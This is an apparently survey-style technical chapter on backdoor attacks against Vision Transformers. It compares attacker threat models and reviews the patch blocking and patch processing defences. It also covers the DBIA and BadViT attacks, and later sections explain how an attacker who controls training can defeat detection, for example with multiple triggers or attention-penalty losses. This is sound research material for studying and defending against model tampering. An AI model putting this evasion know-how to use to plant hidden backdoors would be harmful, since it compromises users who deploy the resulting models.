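# Backdoor attacks on Vision Transformers when the attacker controls training

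## Vision Transformers, backdoors and what the attacker controls

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that recognises images by cutting them into small squares, called patches, and working out how the patches relate to one another. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The network still classifies ordinary images correctly. Some attackers can only slip doctored images into data that someone else trains on. A stronger attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model, so the user sees neither the data nor the training process. What the attacker controlled then largely determines what the user can still find out.

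### From pixels to a class

The Transformer came out of language processing, where it reads a sequence of tokens: words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of numbers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to pictures with as few changes as they could, by turning the picture into a sequence as well. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels, yields

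$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches therefore gives 196 of them, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, 768 numbers in all. The model multiplies these by a matrix learned in training, and the result is the patch's token. Its length, $D$, stays the same through the whole network; in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes in the original paper, it is 768. The model then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, because nothing else in the token records where in the picture the patch came from.

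The model adds a CLS token (short for "class") in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token starts out identical for every image, so all its information about a particular image comes from the patches. After the last layer, a small classifier computes one score per class from the CLS token alone, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Tokens exchange information through attention. From every token the model computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all 197 tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, attention is

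$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of each query and key. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The entry $A_{ij}$ is then the share that token $i$ takes from token $j$'s value. For one image, $A$ is a table of 197 by 197 weights, and its first row shows how much the CLS token draws on each patch.

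This matters for security because one small patch can dominate what the CLS token takes in. If all the scores in the CLS row are equal, each of the 197 tokens gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one patch scores 8 points above all the others, softmax gives it about 94% of the weight, even though it covers only 0.5% of the picture.

Each layer of ViT-Base has 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and works with vectors of length 64, and a further matrix merges the heads' outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Attention and the two-layer network both add their results to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so information added to a token in an early layer can reach the end of the network. ViT-Base has 12 such layers, which produce 144 attention tables per image, and 86 million weights.

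Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older standard for images, start with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine information over larger areas in later layers. In a ViT, any patch can influence the CLS token from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image while others draw on nearby patches.

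### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Later work often returns to this example. The paper defines a trigger as any property of the input that the attacker picks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers triggers that include stickers, faint patterns spread over the whole picture, slight warps, and natural features such as a pair of glasses.

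Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image with true label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t],$$

both over a set of test images that played no part in training. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy as close as possible to that of an honest model, and a high ASR on its own can mislead. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, put a plain BadNets-style patch into a ViT-Base for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, the ASR reached 99.93%. But clean accuracy dropped from 77.34% to 70.23%, and a user who knows what the architecture normally achieves would probably ask questions.

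Comparing ASR figures from different papers also requires care. If the count includes images that already belong to the target class, a model with no backdoor scores about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, the first paper to demonstrate backdoors in ViTs, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) paste the trigger only on images from one chosen source class. Liu and colleagues aim to have triggered images of every class classified as the target, so their ASR measures something different.

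The basic recipe for implanting a backdoor is a training objective with two parts. Liu and colleagues give it in its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_c} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \; + \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{bd}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)), y_t\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the clean training images and $\mathcal{D}_{bd}$ for the images that the attacker selects to carry the trigger. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to the desired label. The left-hand sum keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the right-hand sum trains it to output $y_t$ whenever the trigger is present. Large networks have enough capacity to do both with one set of weights.

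An attacker who only poisons data mixes triggered, relabelled images into the training set, and the victim's own training program minimises both sums without distinguishing them. An attacker who runs the training can write the objective directly and add terms to it. *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) adds one such term, though it attacks Vision Mamba, an architecture that reads the patches one after another and carries a single summary vector forward. The term pulls the summary vector of every triggered image towards the average summary vector of the target class, so that the triggered image resembles the target class inside the network as well as in the output. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the smallest Vision Mamba model reached an ASR of 99.94%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.65% to 78.62%.

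### Five attackers

The attackers below appear in the order they act on a model, from the collection of its data to the moment it runs. Later attackers tend to be more powerful, because a check made before an attacker acts cannot catch the attack. This is not a strict rule. Whoever runs the training can also set weights by hand, as Gu and colleagues point out, and so can do anything that someone who only edits a finished model can do.

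**The data poisoner** adds or alters training examples. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, AGEB, in which the attacker releases a dataset containing mislabelled triggered images and an unsuspecting developer trains on it. The attacker neither controls the training nor knows which model the developer will use. To make the trigger, AGEB uses an already trained ViT to find the pixels to which its last attention layer is most sensitive, then darkens them slightly by replacing each with the lowest value in its neighbourhood. With 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) poisoned, a ViT-Base reached an ASR of 99.85% and a clean accuracy of 98.63%.

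A poisoner needs a trigger that someone else's ordinary training will pick up without help, and the same paper shows that this can be difficult. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, darkening alone gave an ASR of only 70.29% on a small ViT. Adding a faint constant signal raised it to 89.26%, and blending the result with the original picture raised it to 94.78%.

Correctly labelled images can also implant a backdoor. Subramanya and colleagues used an earlier method to make images that look like the target class, carry its label and show no trigger, but whose features inside the network resemble those of triggered images. They added 600 of these images, about 0.05% of ImageNet, and retrained only the last layer of a ViT-Base. The attack success rate was 61.4%, and clean accuracy was within 0.05 points of the unpoisoned model's.

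**The trainer** controls the data, loss function, randomness and final weights, which the literature calls full training control. Gu and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can get this control. In the first, the user sends a training set and a network design to a cloud service and gets weights back. The user then measures accuracy on held-out images that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model if it reaches a target $a^*$. In the second, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and adapts it to a new task. Liu and colleagues give their attacker complete control over architecture, parameters and training, and let the attacker publish the result as open source. Neighbouring fields still use this assumption. In *FreqDoor* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, the attacker is a developer, a model provider or a fine-tuning service.

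The held-out test barely constrains this attacker. The test images carry no trigger, so a backdoored model can meet any accuracy target that a clean model would meet.

**The checkpoint editor** starts from a checkpoint, a file of trained weights that someone else has released. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the attacker uses no images, does no training and leaves the architecture unchanged. The attacker rewrites a small fraction of the weights in milliseconds and republishes the file. This attacker needs far fewer resources than the trainer, but cannot test on real images whether the edit did any damage.

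**The service provider** keeps the model after training, so it can also supply part of the input. It controls everything except the customer's images. In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) consider a cloud company that adapts a ViT to a customer's task by adding a few learned tokens, called prompt tokens, beside the image patches. The company can attach or remove one more token at any time, and the backdoor works only while that token is attached. If a customer tests the service while the token is absent, the model classifies even triggered images correctly.

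**The memory corrupter** changes the weights while the model runs, usually with Rowhammer, and leaves training and the checkpoint alone. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges, and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows can drain a charge and flip a bit. *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) applied this to ViTs, assuming that the attacker can flip any chosen bit after profiling the memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes assumptions of that kind. It estimates that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, in different places on every chip, and notes that hammering also flips unintended bits. Its own attack starts from a map of the flips that a given chip allows, and reached an ASR close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83% on three chips. The tests used two CNNs on CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence about a ViT with 86 million weights.

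| Attacker | Can change | Cannot change | What the defender still holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | Training images and their labels | Loss function, training run, final weights | The data, the training run, the finished model, every input at test time | Guo and colleagues |
| Trainer | Data, loss function, randomness, final weights | The user's private test images | The finished weights, some clean images, every input at test time | Liu and colleagues |
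| Checkpoint editor | Weights of a released model | The original training, the architecture | The same as against the trainer, plus the original file if it is still public | Shen and colleagues |
| Service provider | The model, and extra tokens fed in with each image | The user's images | The images sent and the answers received | Yang and colleagues |
| Memory corrupter | Bits of the weights while the model runs | The stored checkpoint, the training | An intact stored copy, the hardware, inputs and outputs at run time | Zheng and colleagues |

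### What full training control takes away from the defender

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) sorts defences into four groups by when they act: before training, during training, after training, and at inference, when the model is in use. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes what the first three groups require. Those requirements determine which of these defences can be used when the attacker controls training.

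A defence that acts before training needs the training data. It finds and removes images that stand out, for instance because they form a small, tight cluster in the network's internal features. A defence that acts during training needs control of the training run. Networks tend to learn poisoned examples unusually fast, so one well-known method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, picks out the images whose loss falls early and then trains the model to forget them.

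When the attacker does the training, the user of a downloaded model has no control over training and no dataset to filter. Even if the attacker supplies a dataset, nothing shows that the model was trained on it, so a backdoored checkpoint can come with a clean dataset. Retraining from scratch on trusted data would avoid the problem, but it would also remove the reason for downloading the model. Shen and colleagues also conclude that the defender in their setting cannot rely on the training data or process, and they test their attack only against defences that a recipient of the model could apply. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on language models, likewise distinguishes a defender who trains the model from one who receives it with its parameters.

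The user can still defend against a backdoor by inspecting or repairing the model. Abbasi and colleagues describe the main techniques. To inspect the model, the user can search for the smallest image change that makes it put every picture in one class, which may reveal the trigger, or look for neurons that respond only to the trigger. To repair it, the user can prune suspicious neurons and then do some retraining on clean images. Abbasi and colleagues also note that the search fails when the trigger is large, spread out or different for every image, and that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor to survive it. Ordinary retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. After Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

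The other remaining kind, a test-time defence, works on each image as it arrives and tries to detect or destroy the trigger. STRIP, an established method for CNNs, mixes the incoming image with other images and checks how the prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary image becomes uncertain, while a triggered image tends to keep its label. For ViTs, the two best-known test-time defences are patch blocking, which covers the region that draws the most attention, and patch processing, which drops or shuffles patches and checks whether the label changes.

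Researchers evaluate a detector by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of triggered images it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean images it flags by mistake. Even a low FPR can produce many false alarms when triggered images are rare. If one image in a thousand carries a trigger, a detector with an FPR of 5% raises about 50 false alarms for every triggered image.

Full control also weakens the remaining defences, because the attacker knows them and can train against them. For example, the attacker can add a loss term that penalises unusual attention to evade a defence that looks for it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that many defences that work well on CNNs are much less effective on ViTs. Detection also has a theoretical limit, since cryptographic constructions exist for backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

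### Is such an attacker realistic?

Guo and colleagues object to studies that give the attacker the training process or the training dataset, an assumption that they say "can not be applied in the real world". Their objection to dataset access is hard to reconcile with their own attack, AGEB, in which someone inserts mislabelled images into a training dataset and republishes it. The objection also doesn't fit one of the studies they cite, by Subramanya and colleagues, whose attacker leaves poisoned images on the web for a victim to download and has no access to the training procedure.

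Zheng and colleagues argue that the poisoning attacker is the unrealistic one, because outsiders normally cannot access the original training data and scanning may remove poisoned images before training begins. They also argue that average users cannot afford to train a ViT, so they download one instead. Liu and colleagues call full control practical for the same reason, and add that many users outsource training. Shen and colleagues point to public model hubs, where an attacker can republish a tampered checkpoint to people who never saw how the original was made. Wu and Zhang defend their assumption only by citing earlier attacks that share it.

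The cost argument is sound, though limited. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that their middle-sized model, trained on a public set of 14 million images, would take about 30 days on a standard eight-core cloud machine. Their largest model took 2,500 core-days. Adapting a finished model to a new task takes a small fraction of that computation. Outsourcing also happens in practice. Gu and colleagues note that the price of a 16-processor Amazon machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before a large machine-learning conference's deadline in 2017.

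But heavy use of other people's models shows only that users are exposed. The attacker must still get a particular victim to choose the malicious copy, and neither camp cites a recorded attack in its threat model. The strongest evidence on this point predates ViTs. Gu and colleagues surveyed how people obtained pre-trained models and found that the usual channels often gave an attacker an opportunity to substitute a backdoored one.

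I think the two camps describe different victims. A developer who trains on scraped or shared images has to worry about someone poisoning that data, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites recent work that treats poisoning of web-scale datasets as a practical concern. A developer who downloads a checkpoint has to worry about whoever made it or last edited it. Guo and colleagues' objection is too sweeping for the second developer, who may well be more common among users of large ViTs.

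## Two test-time defences built for poisoned data

Two research groups published patch blocking and patch processing in June 2022 as defences against data poisoning. Researchers who design new ViT backdoors now routinely test them against both. The success rates the two groups reported from 2022 to 2024 are historical results for backdoors learned through ordinary training on poisoned images.

### Patch blocking

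If a small trigger decides the model's answer, a map of the image regions that most influenced that answer should highlight the trigger. The defender can then cover the highlighted region and run the model again.

Subramanya and colleagues proposed this in 2022 for an attacker with no access to the training procedure. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the same work, also allows for a victim who outsources training to the adversary, but its experiments only cover poisoning. The main ones use the correctly labelled, trigger-free poisoned images described earlier, for ten pairs of source and target classes, such as lighter and bee. Retraining changes only the model's last layer.

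To make such an image, the attacker takes a picture $t$ of a bee and a picture $\tilde{s}$ of a lighter with the trigger pasted on. With $g$ for the network's internal features, the poisoned image $z$ is the solution of

$$\min_z \; \lVert g(z) - g(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon .$$

The constraint keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of the bee picture, so a person sees a bee. The objective pulls the features towards those of the triggered lighter. Once the last layer has learned to assign such features to the class "bee", it also classifies a lighter with the trigger as a bee.

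Because the lower layers are frozen, the poisoning doesn't change the attention heads. For any given image, the backdoored ViT-Base computes the same 144 attention maps as the clean model it started from. When the trigger draws a lot of attention in these experiments, the poisoning did not cause it.

**Finding the trigger.** To see what the model relied on, the researchers computed interpretation maps, which score each region of an image by its contribution to the predicted class. For CNNs they mainly used Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late convolutional layer with how strongly the class score depends on them. For ViTs they used GradRollout, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score, averages over the heads, and combines the layers. A patch scores highly if information from it flowed towards the CLS token and the predicted class depended on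 that information.

On triggered images, the ViT maps highlighted the trigger. The hottest region of the CNN maps missed it, even when the attack had worked. The 2022 version measures the overlap between the trigger and the region the defence chose to cover, dividing the area the two squares share by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.039 for the CNN ResNet50. If the two squares are the same size, these scores mean they share about 64% and 8% of their area, respectively.

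| Model | Type | Overlap with trigger | ASR, undefended → blocked | Accuracy, undefended → blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ViT | 0.47 | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.04% → 76.94% |
| CaiT | ViT with extra class-attention layers | 0.66 | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.72% → 74.20% |
| PatchConv | CNN with a final attention block | 0.27 | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.26% → 76.00% |
| VGG16 | CNN | 0.19 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.59% → 58.95% |
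| ResNet18 | CNN | 0.07 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.67% → 55.37% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 0.039 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.94% → 63.53% |

To check whether Grad-CAM was at fault, the group tried two other mapping methods on ResNet18. The ASR after blocking stayed between 42% and 43%, so they attribute the failure to the architecture. But the contrast between ViTs and CNNs applies only to triggers that first appear at test time. The 2024 version notes that earlier researchers had located triggers in CNNs after BadNets attacks, where the trigger is present during training.

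A separate experiment in the 2024 version suggests why attention matters here. The researchers trained a ViT-Small from scratch with self-attention replaced by layers that mix patches using fixed weights. The ASR of the hidden-trigger attack fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.19% to 72.65%. Unlike fixed weights, attention lets a patch's content increase its share of the mix, which makes the trigger both more powerful and easier to find.

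The first version of the defence placed a black square around the hottest point of the map. The 2024 version adds up the map's values over a sliding window and covers the window with the highest total, so a single stray point doesn't determine where the square goes. In the main experiments the square measured 30 by 30 pixels, the same size as the trigger and about 2% of the picture. The model then classifies the covered image, and the user keeps this second answer. The defence doesn't check whether a trigger is present, so every image gets a black square, including clean ones.

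For ViT-Base, blocking lowered the ASR by 45 points and clean accuracy by 2.1 points. It also raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 21.4% to 66%. This is close to the best one could expect, since the model with blocking correctly classified only 73.2% of the clean images from the same classes.

The CNNs lost between 10 and 13 points of accuracy under the same treatment, so ViT-Base lost less accuracy partly because it copes well with missing pieces of an image. Not all ViTs do this well. CaiT's maps located the trigger best of all six models, but CaiT still lost 7.5 points of accuracy and kept an ASR of 31%.

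Results also vary widely across the ten pairs of classes behind each average. Blocking cut the ASR from 84% to 6% for electric locomotives that the attacker wanted classified as tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% for the mountain bike and iPod pair. Each figure comes from the 50 validation images of one source class, so a difference of a few points between pairs means little.

The defender has to guess how large the trigger is. According to the 2024 version, squares from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels all lowered the ASR, and a square of exactly the trigger's size lowered it most. Speed is another limitation, because each image goes through the model twice and the gradients for the map require a backward pass.

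Blocking did much less against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture, so a single square leaves most of the trigger intact. Blocking lowered the ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while a black square in a random place lowered it to 39.6%.

The group got its best results by changing the training too. In one variant, the trainer removes the tokens with the highest map values from each training image, which forces the model to use more of the picture. Combined with blocking at test time, this reduced the ASR to 8.0% and raised accuracy on clean source-class images to 82.67%. The variant requires control of the training, so someone who downloads a checkpoint can use only the test-time blocking.

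### Patch processing

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, instead leave the trigger in place, disturb the image many times, and count how often the predicted label changes.

In their threat model, a user trains an image classifier on third-party data and checks its accuracy on clean held-out images. The attacker can add poisoned samples to the training data but can't modify the model architecture, the training settings or the inference pipeline. In the experiments, the attacker put triggers on fewer than 10% of the training images and changed their labels to the target class. The researchers fine-tuned two kinds of ViT and several CNNs on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

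The tests used two kinds of trigger. A patch trigger occupies a small area, such as the square that BadNets puts in one corner. A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. ReFool, for example, overlays what looks like a window reflection. Both kinds worked well without a defence. On ViTs, BadNets reached an ASR above 95% on every dataset.

Patch dropping and patch shuffling both start by cutting the image into a grid of squares, which may be larger or smaller than the model's own patches. Dropping removes some of the squares at random, while shuffling puts all of them in random order. The model adds its position vectors after the shuffle, so it treats each square as belonging where it landed.

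Dropping patches affects clean images and images with a patch trigger differently. An object usually covers many patches, and a ViT can recognise it from those that remain, whereas the evidence for the attacker's label is in one corner. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, clean accuracy fell only slightly even when almost half of the image was dropped. Doan and colleagues found that the ASR fell sharply after a small loss of content, and that the model's predictions varied more on triggered images than on clean ones.

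Repeating the test helps because one trial would usually miss a small trigger. On an 8 by 8 grid, dropping a tenth of the image removes about six squares, so a trigger that fits inside one square disappears in roughly one trial out of eleven. Over 20 trials, it disappears at least once with a probability of about 86%.

For blended triggers, shuffling the squares works better than dropping them. Dropping a few squares leaves most of a faint overall pattern in place, and the researchers found no consistent difference between ViTs and CNNs when they tried it. Shuffling separates clean images from poisoned ones. It scrambles the object, so clean accuracy on ViTs fell a lot, but the ASR fell only a little. Doan and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn to recognise a blended trigger regardless of position, which would explain why a scrambled trigger still works.

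Dropping image patches changes the predicted label unusually often for inputs with a patch trigger, and shuffling them changes it unusually rarely for inputs with a blended trigger, which makes both kinds of trigger detectable.

**Setting the thresholds.** Let $\hat{y}$ be the label that the model predicts for the untouched image, and let $d_i$ and $s_i$ be its labels after the random dropping and the random shuffling in trial $i$. The defence runs $T$ trials of each and counts the label flips:

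$$n_d = \#\{\, i \le T : d_i \neq \hat{y} \,\}, \qquad n_s = \#\{\, i \le T : s_i \neq \hat{y} \,\}.$$

The defender first computes both counts on a small set of clean images, fewer than 1,000 in the experiments. The threshold $k_d$ for dropping is the 90th percentile of the clean counts, and the threshold $k_s$ for shuffling is the 10th percentile. When the model is in use, the defence flags an image if

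$$n_d > k_d \quad \text{or} \quad n_s < k_s .$$

The defender therefore doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect. The percentiles also limit false alarms. On clean images like those used for calibration, each test should flag at most about a tenth, and the two together at most about a fifth.

The table gives the original detection results for ViT and for ResNet18, with the paper's true negative rates converted to FPR.

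| Trigger | Dataset | ViT: TPR | ViT: FPR | ResNet18: TPR | ResNet18: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 90.08% | 0.52% | 88.80% | 10.67% |
| Patch (BadNets) | GTSRB | 94.89% | 1.22% | 93.80% | 10.01% |
| Patch (BadNets) | TinyImageNet | 95.80% | 35.25% | 99.00% | 43.52% |
| Blended (ReFool) | CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 16.80% | 48.90% | 10.70% |
| Blended (ReFool) | GTSRB | 84.10% | 4.40% | 80.20% | 3.40% |
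| Blended (ReFool) | TinyImageNet | 90.90% | 12.30% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

Doan and colleagues write that the defence wrongly flags clean images in ViTs less than 3% of the time under BadNets. Their figures support this for ViT only on the two easier datasets. On TinyImageNet the defence flagged 35% of clean images, well above the 20% that the percentiles should allow. If one image in a thousand carries a trigger, that means about 350 false alarms for every triggered image, and a user would soon switch the detector off. The same paper found that ViTs lost more clean accuracy under dropping on TinyImageNet than on the other datasets. This fits the high false alarm rate, since it also shows that clean images there change label more easily.

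The researchers also considered a defender who trains on possibly poisoned data and has no clean images for calibration. This defender trains for 50 epochs, discards every training image that looks suspicious, and retrains on the rest. For dropping, the threshold is zero, so a single label flip makes an image suspicious. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the retrained ViT had a clean accuracy of 98.94% and an ASR of 10.01%, about the same as a model with no backdoor on ten classes. Like the training-time version of patch blocking, this procedure can't help someone who receives only a checkpoint.

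That user is left with test-time detection, and the 2022 detection rates haven't held up reliably. Liu and colleagues reran patch processing in 2026 against plain BadNets on CIFAR-10, and it caught 3.4% of the triggered images while flagging 10.4% of the clean ones. Across all the attacks they tried, its TPR averaged 10.34%, about the same as its FPR. Yet Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, measured TPRs of 87% to 91% on three attacks aimed at ViT-based models, with FPRs of 18% to 27%. The two groups used different models and datasets, but no single difference obviously accounts for a gap this large. The method's performance seems to depend heavily on its setup. It is also slow, because every image needs $2T$ extra passes through the model. Huang and colleagues timed it at 0.67 to 0.83 seconds per image.

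### What the defences assume about the trigger

Both defences rely on behaviour typical of triggers. The table lists that behaviour for each defence and explains why a trigger showed it in the original experiments.

| Assumption | Defence | Why it held in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger sits in one place | Patch blocking; patch dropping | The attacker pasted one small square on each image |
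| The trigger matters more to the interpretation map than anything else in the image | Patch blocking | The trigger dominated the maps of a model with untouched attention layers |
| The trigger is about as large as the black square, or smaller | Patch blocking | The defenders knew its size |
| A patch trigger loses its hold on the label when a few squares disappear | Patch dropping | The model had learned one small square in one corner |
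| A blended trigger keeps its label under shuffling more often than a clean image does | Patch shuffling | Ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked in any position |

Nothing forces any of these on an attacker who controls training.

The first is the weakest, because the attacker chooses where to paste the trigger when the model is already in use. A trainer can teach the model to respond to the trigger in any patch and then paste it several times, so covering one region leaves the other copies. On an 8 by 8 grid, dropping six squares can't remove every copy if they sit in ten different squares. When Liu and colleagues put their trigger in ten patches, the ASR under patch blocking was at least 99.99% on all four of their datasets. Retraining isn't necessary to exploit this weakness. Shen and colleagues, who write a backdoor directly into the weights, still had an ASR of 98.82% under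 patch blocking with three triggers in the image, though only 14.38% with two.

The assumption that ties patch blocking most closely to data poisoning is that the trigger receives high attention. An attacker who only poisons data has to accept whatever attention the victim's training gives the trigger, but one who controls training can penalise any difference between the attention on a triggered image and on its clean original. The trigger then stands out much less in the interpretation map. Liu and colleagues did this, and *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) describes an attack built around the same aim.

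The size assumption fails for triggers that cover the whole image, which a poisoner can also use, as the WaNet result shows. Patch shuffling is meant to catch such triggers, but it relies on a side effect of ordinary training. A poisoned model learns to give the target label when the pattern is present, but its training objective doesn't specify how it should respond to a shuffled image. An attacker who writes the objective can specify that too. The defence only flags images that change label unusually often under dropping or unusually rarely under shuffling, so a triggered image that changes label about as often as a clean one passes both tests.

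The attacker's intended use of the backdoor can still impose some of these limits. Someone who wants to fool a camera with a sticker can't easily warp the whole scene, and may have room for only one sticker. Patch blocking is still somewhat useful against this attacker if the sticker stands out in the interpretation map, and whether it does depends on how the attacker trained the model.

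## BadViT and TrojViT: triggers that capture attention

Patch blocking works only if the trigger stands out in a map of what the model relied on, and the first attacks designed for ViTs did not hide their triggers. DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT, developed by three research groups between 2021 and 2023, use triggers built to draw as much attention as possible, because a patch that dominates what the CLS token takes in has a good chance of deciding the class. Newer attacks try to leave the model's attention looking normal. Researchers now use the three older attacks mostly as baselines, but they still show clearly what a strong trigger does inside a ViT.

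### DBIA: a backdoor made with substitute images

The earliest attack is *DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Its attacker is a checkpoint editor who has a trained model but none of its training images, and who retrains part of the model. For example, an insider at an online model repository could add a backdoor to someone else's ViT and replace the original file.

The attack is harder because the attacker has to retrain the model on images unlike its original training data. To attack ImageNet models, DBIA used 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images, all carrying the trigger and the target label. Retraining on a single label normally teaches a model to give that label to everything. DBIA limits the damage in two ways. It first adjusts the pixels of a 48 by 48 trigger until the last layer's attention falls on the trigger and as little as possible on the image behind it, so the unsuitable image has little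 influence. It then retrains only a small share of the weights near the end of the network, at most 6%, and limits how far each one can move.

On DeiT, a family of ViTs that needs less training data than the original, the attack took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The ASR on real ImageNet images was 97.38%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.72% to 81.57%. The original ViT was harder to attack. Its ASR was 99.98% on the substitute images but only 79.25% on real ones. An attacker who has only substitutes could measure only the first rate.

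Lv and colleagues also tried the method on two CNNs, using Grad-CAM maps instead of attention. The ASR stayed at about 33%, while clean accuracy fell by 12 points on ResNet50 and 18 on VGG19. They attribute this to CNN maps being a poorer guide to what the model uses.

### BadViT: an optimised patch for poisoned data

BadViT followed in 2023 with *You Are Catching My Attention*, in which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues first compared how ViTs and CNNs respond to the same poisoned images. They retrained four ImageNet models on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger. The first trigger was a white 16 by 16 pixel square that exactly filled the top-left patch. The second was the same square moved 8 pixels right and down, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches. The third was a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image.

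| Model | Type | ASR, square fills one patch | ASR, square overlaps four patches | ASR, faintest blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | ViT | 96.29% | 91.07% | 21.21% |
| DeiT-Small | ViT | 96.30% | 94.04% | 21.64% |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 91.53% | 92.43% | 94.83% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 94.08% | 94.58% | 94.73% |

Moving the square off the grid lowered the ViTs' ASR by 2 to 5 points and barely changed the CNNs'. This fits how a ViT processes an image, because a square that fills a patch controls a whole token, while the shifted square covers only a quarter of each patch it overlaps. The effect is small, though, and the researchers trained each model for only one epoch. The gap for blended pictures is much larger, but it closed when they doubled the blending strength during training, which raised the ASR on both ViTs above 91%.

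**Making the patch attractive.** A white square gets whatever attention the model happens to give it. BadViT instead optimises the square's pixels on the clean model before any poisoning takes place. With $A^{(l)}$ for the attention table of layer $l$, the average attention that patch $k$ receives from the $K$ patches is

$$r_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A^{(l)}_{jk}.$$

The optimisation changes the trigger's pixels to maximise $r_k^{(l)}$ in every layer at once. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so any attention the trigger gains comes from patches that show the object. By default the trigger goes in the top-left corner, where the model rarely attends to anything in a clean image.

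This objective doesn't include the target class. Before poisoning, the triggers caused the model to classify at most 0.02% of images as that class. The model learns to link the trigger to the class through ordinary training on relabelled images, and the optimised patch makes that link easy to learn.

**What the attacker controls.** Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the pretrained model's architecture and weights and has part of its training data, but can't change the loss or the training schedule. This attacker is therefore a data poisoner, but knows more than the one in AGEB, who doesn't know which model the victim will use. That knowledge is plausible when the victim fine-tunes a public checkpoint, which the attacker can also download. An attacker who controls training can use the same trigger.

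BadViT reached an ASR of 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, a family of ViTs built for speed. Clean accuracy on DeiT-Base fell from 81.74% to 81.00%, and DeiT-Tiny lost none. The LeViT models lost between 1.2 and 1.5 points.

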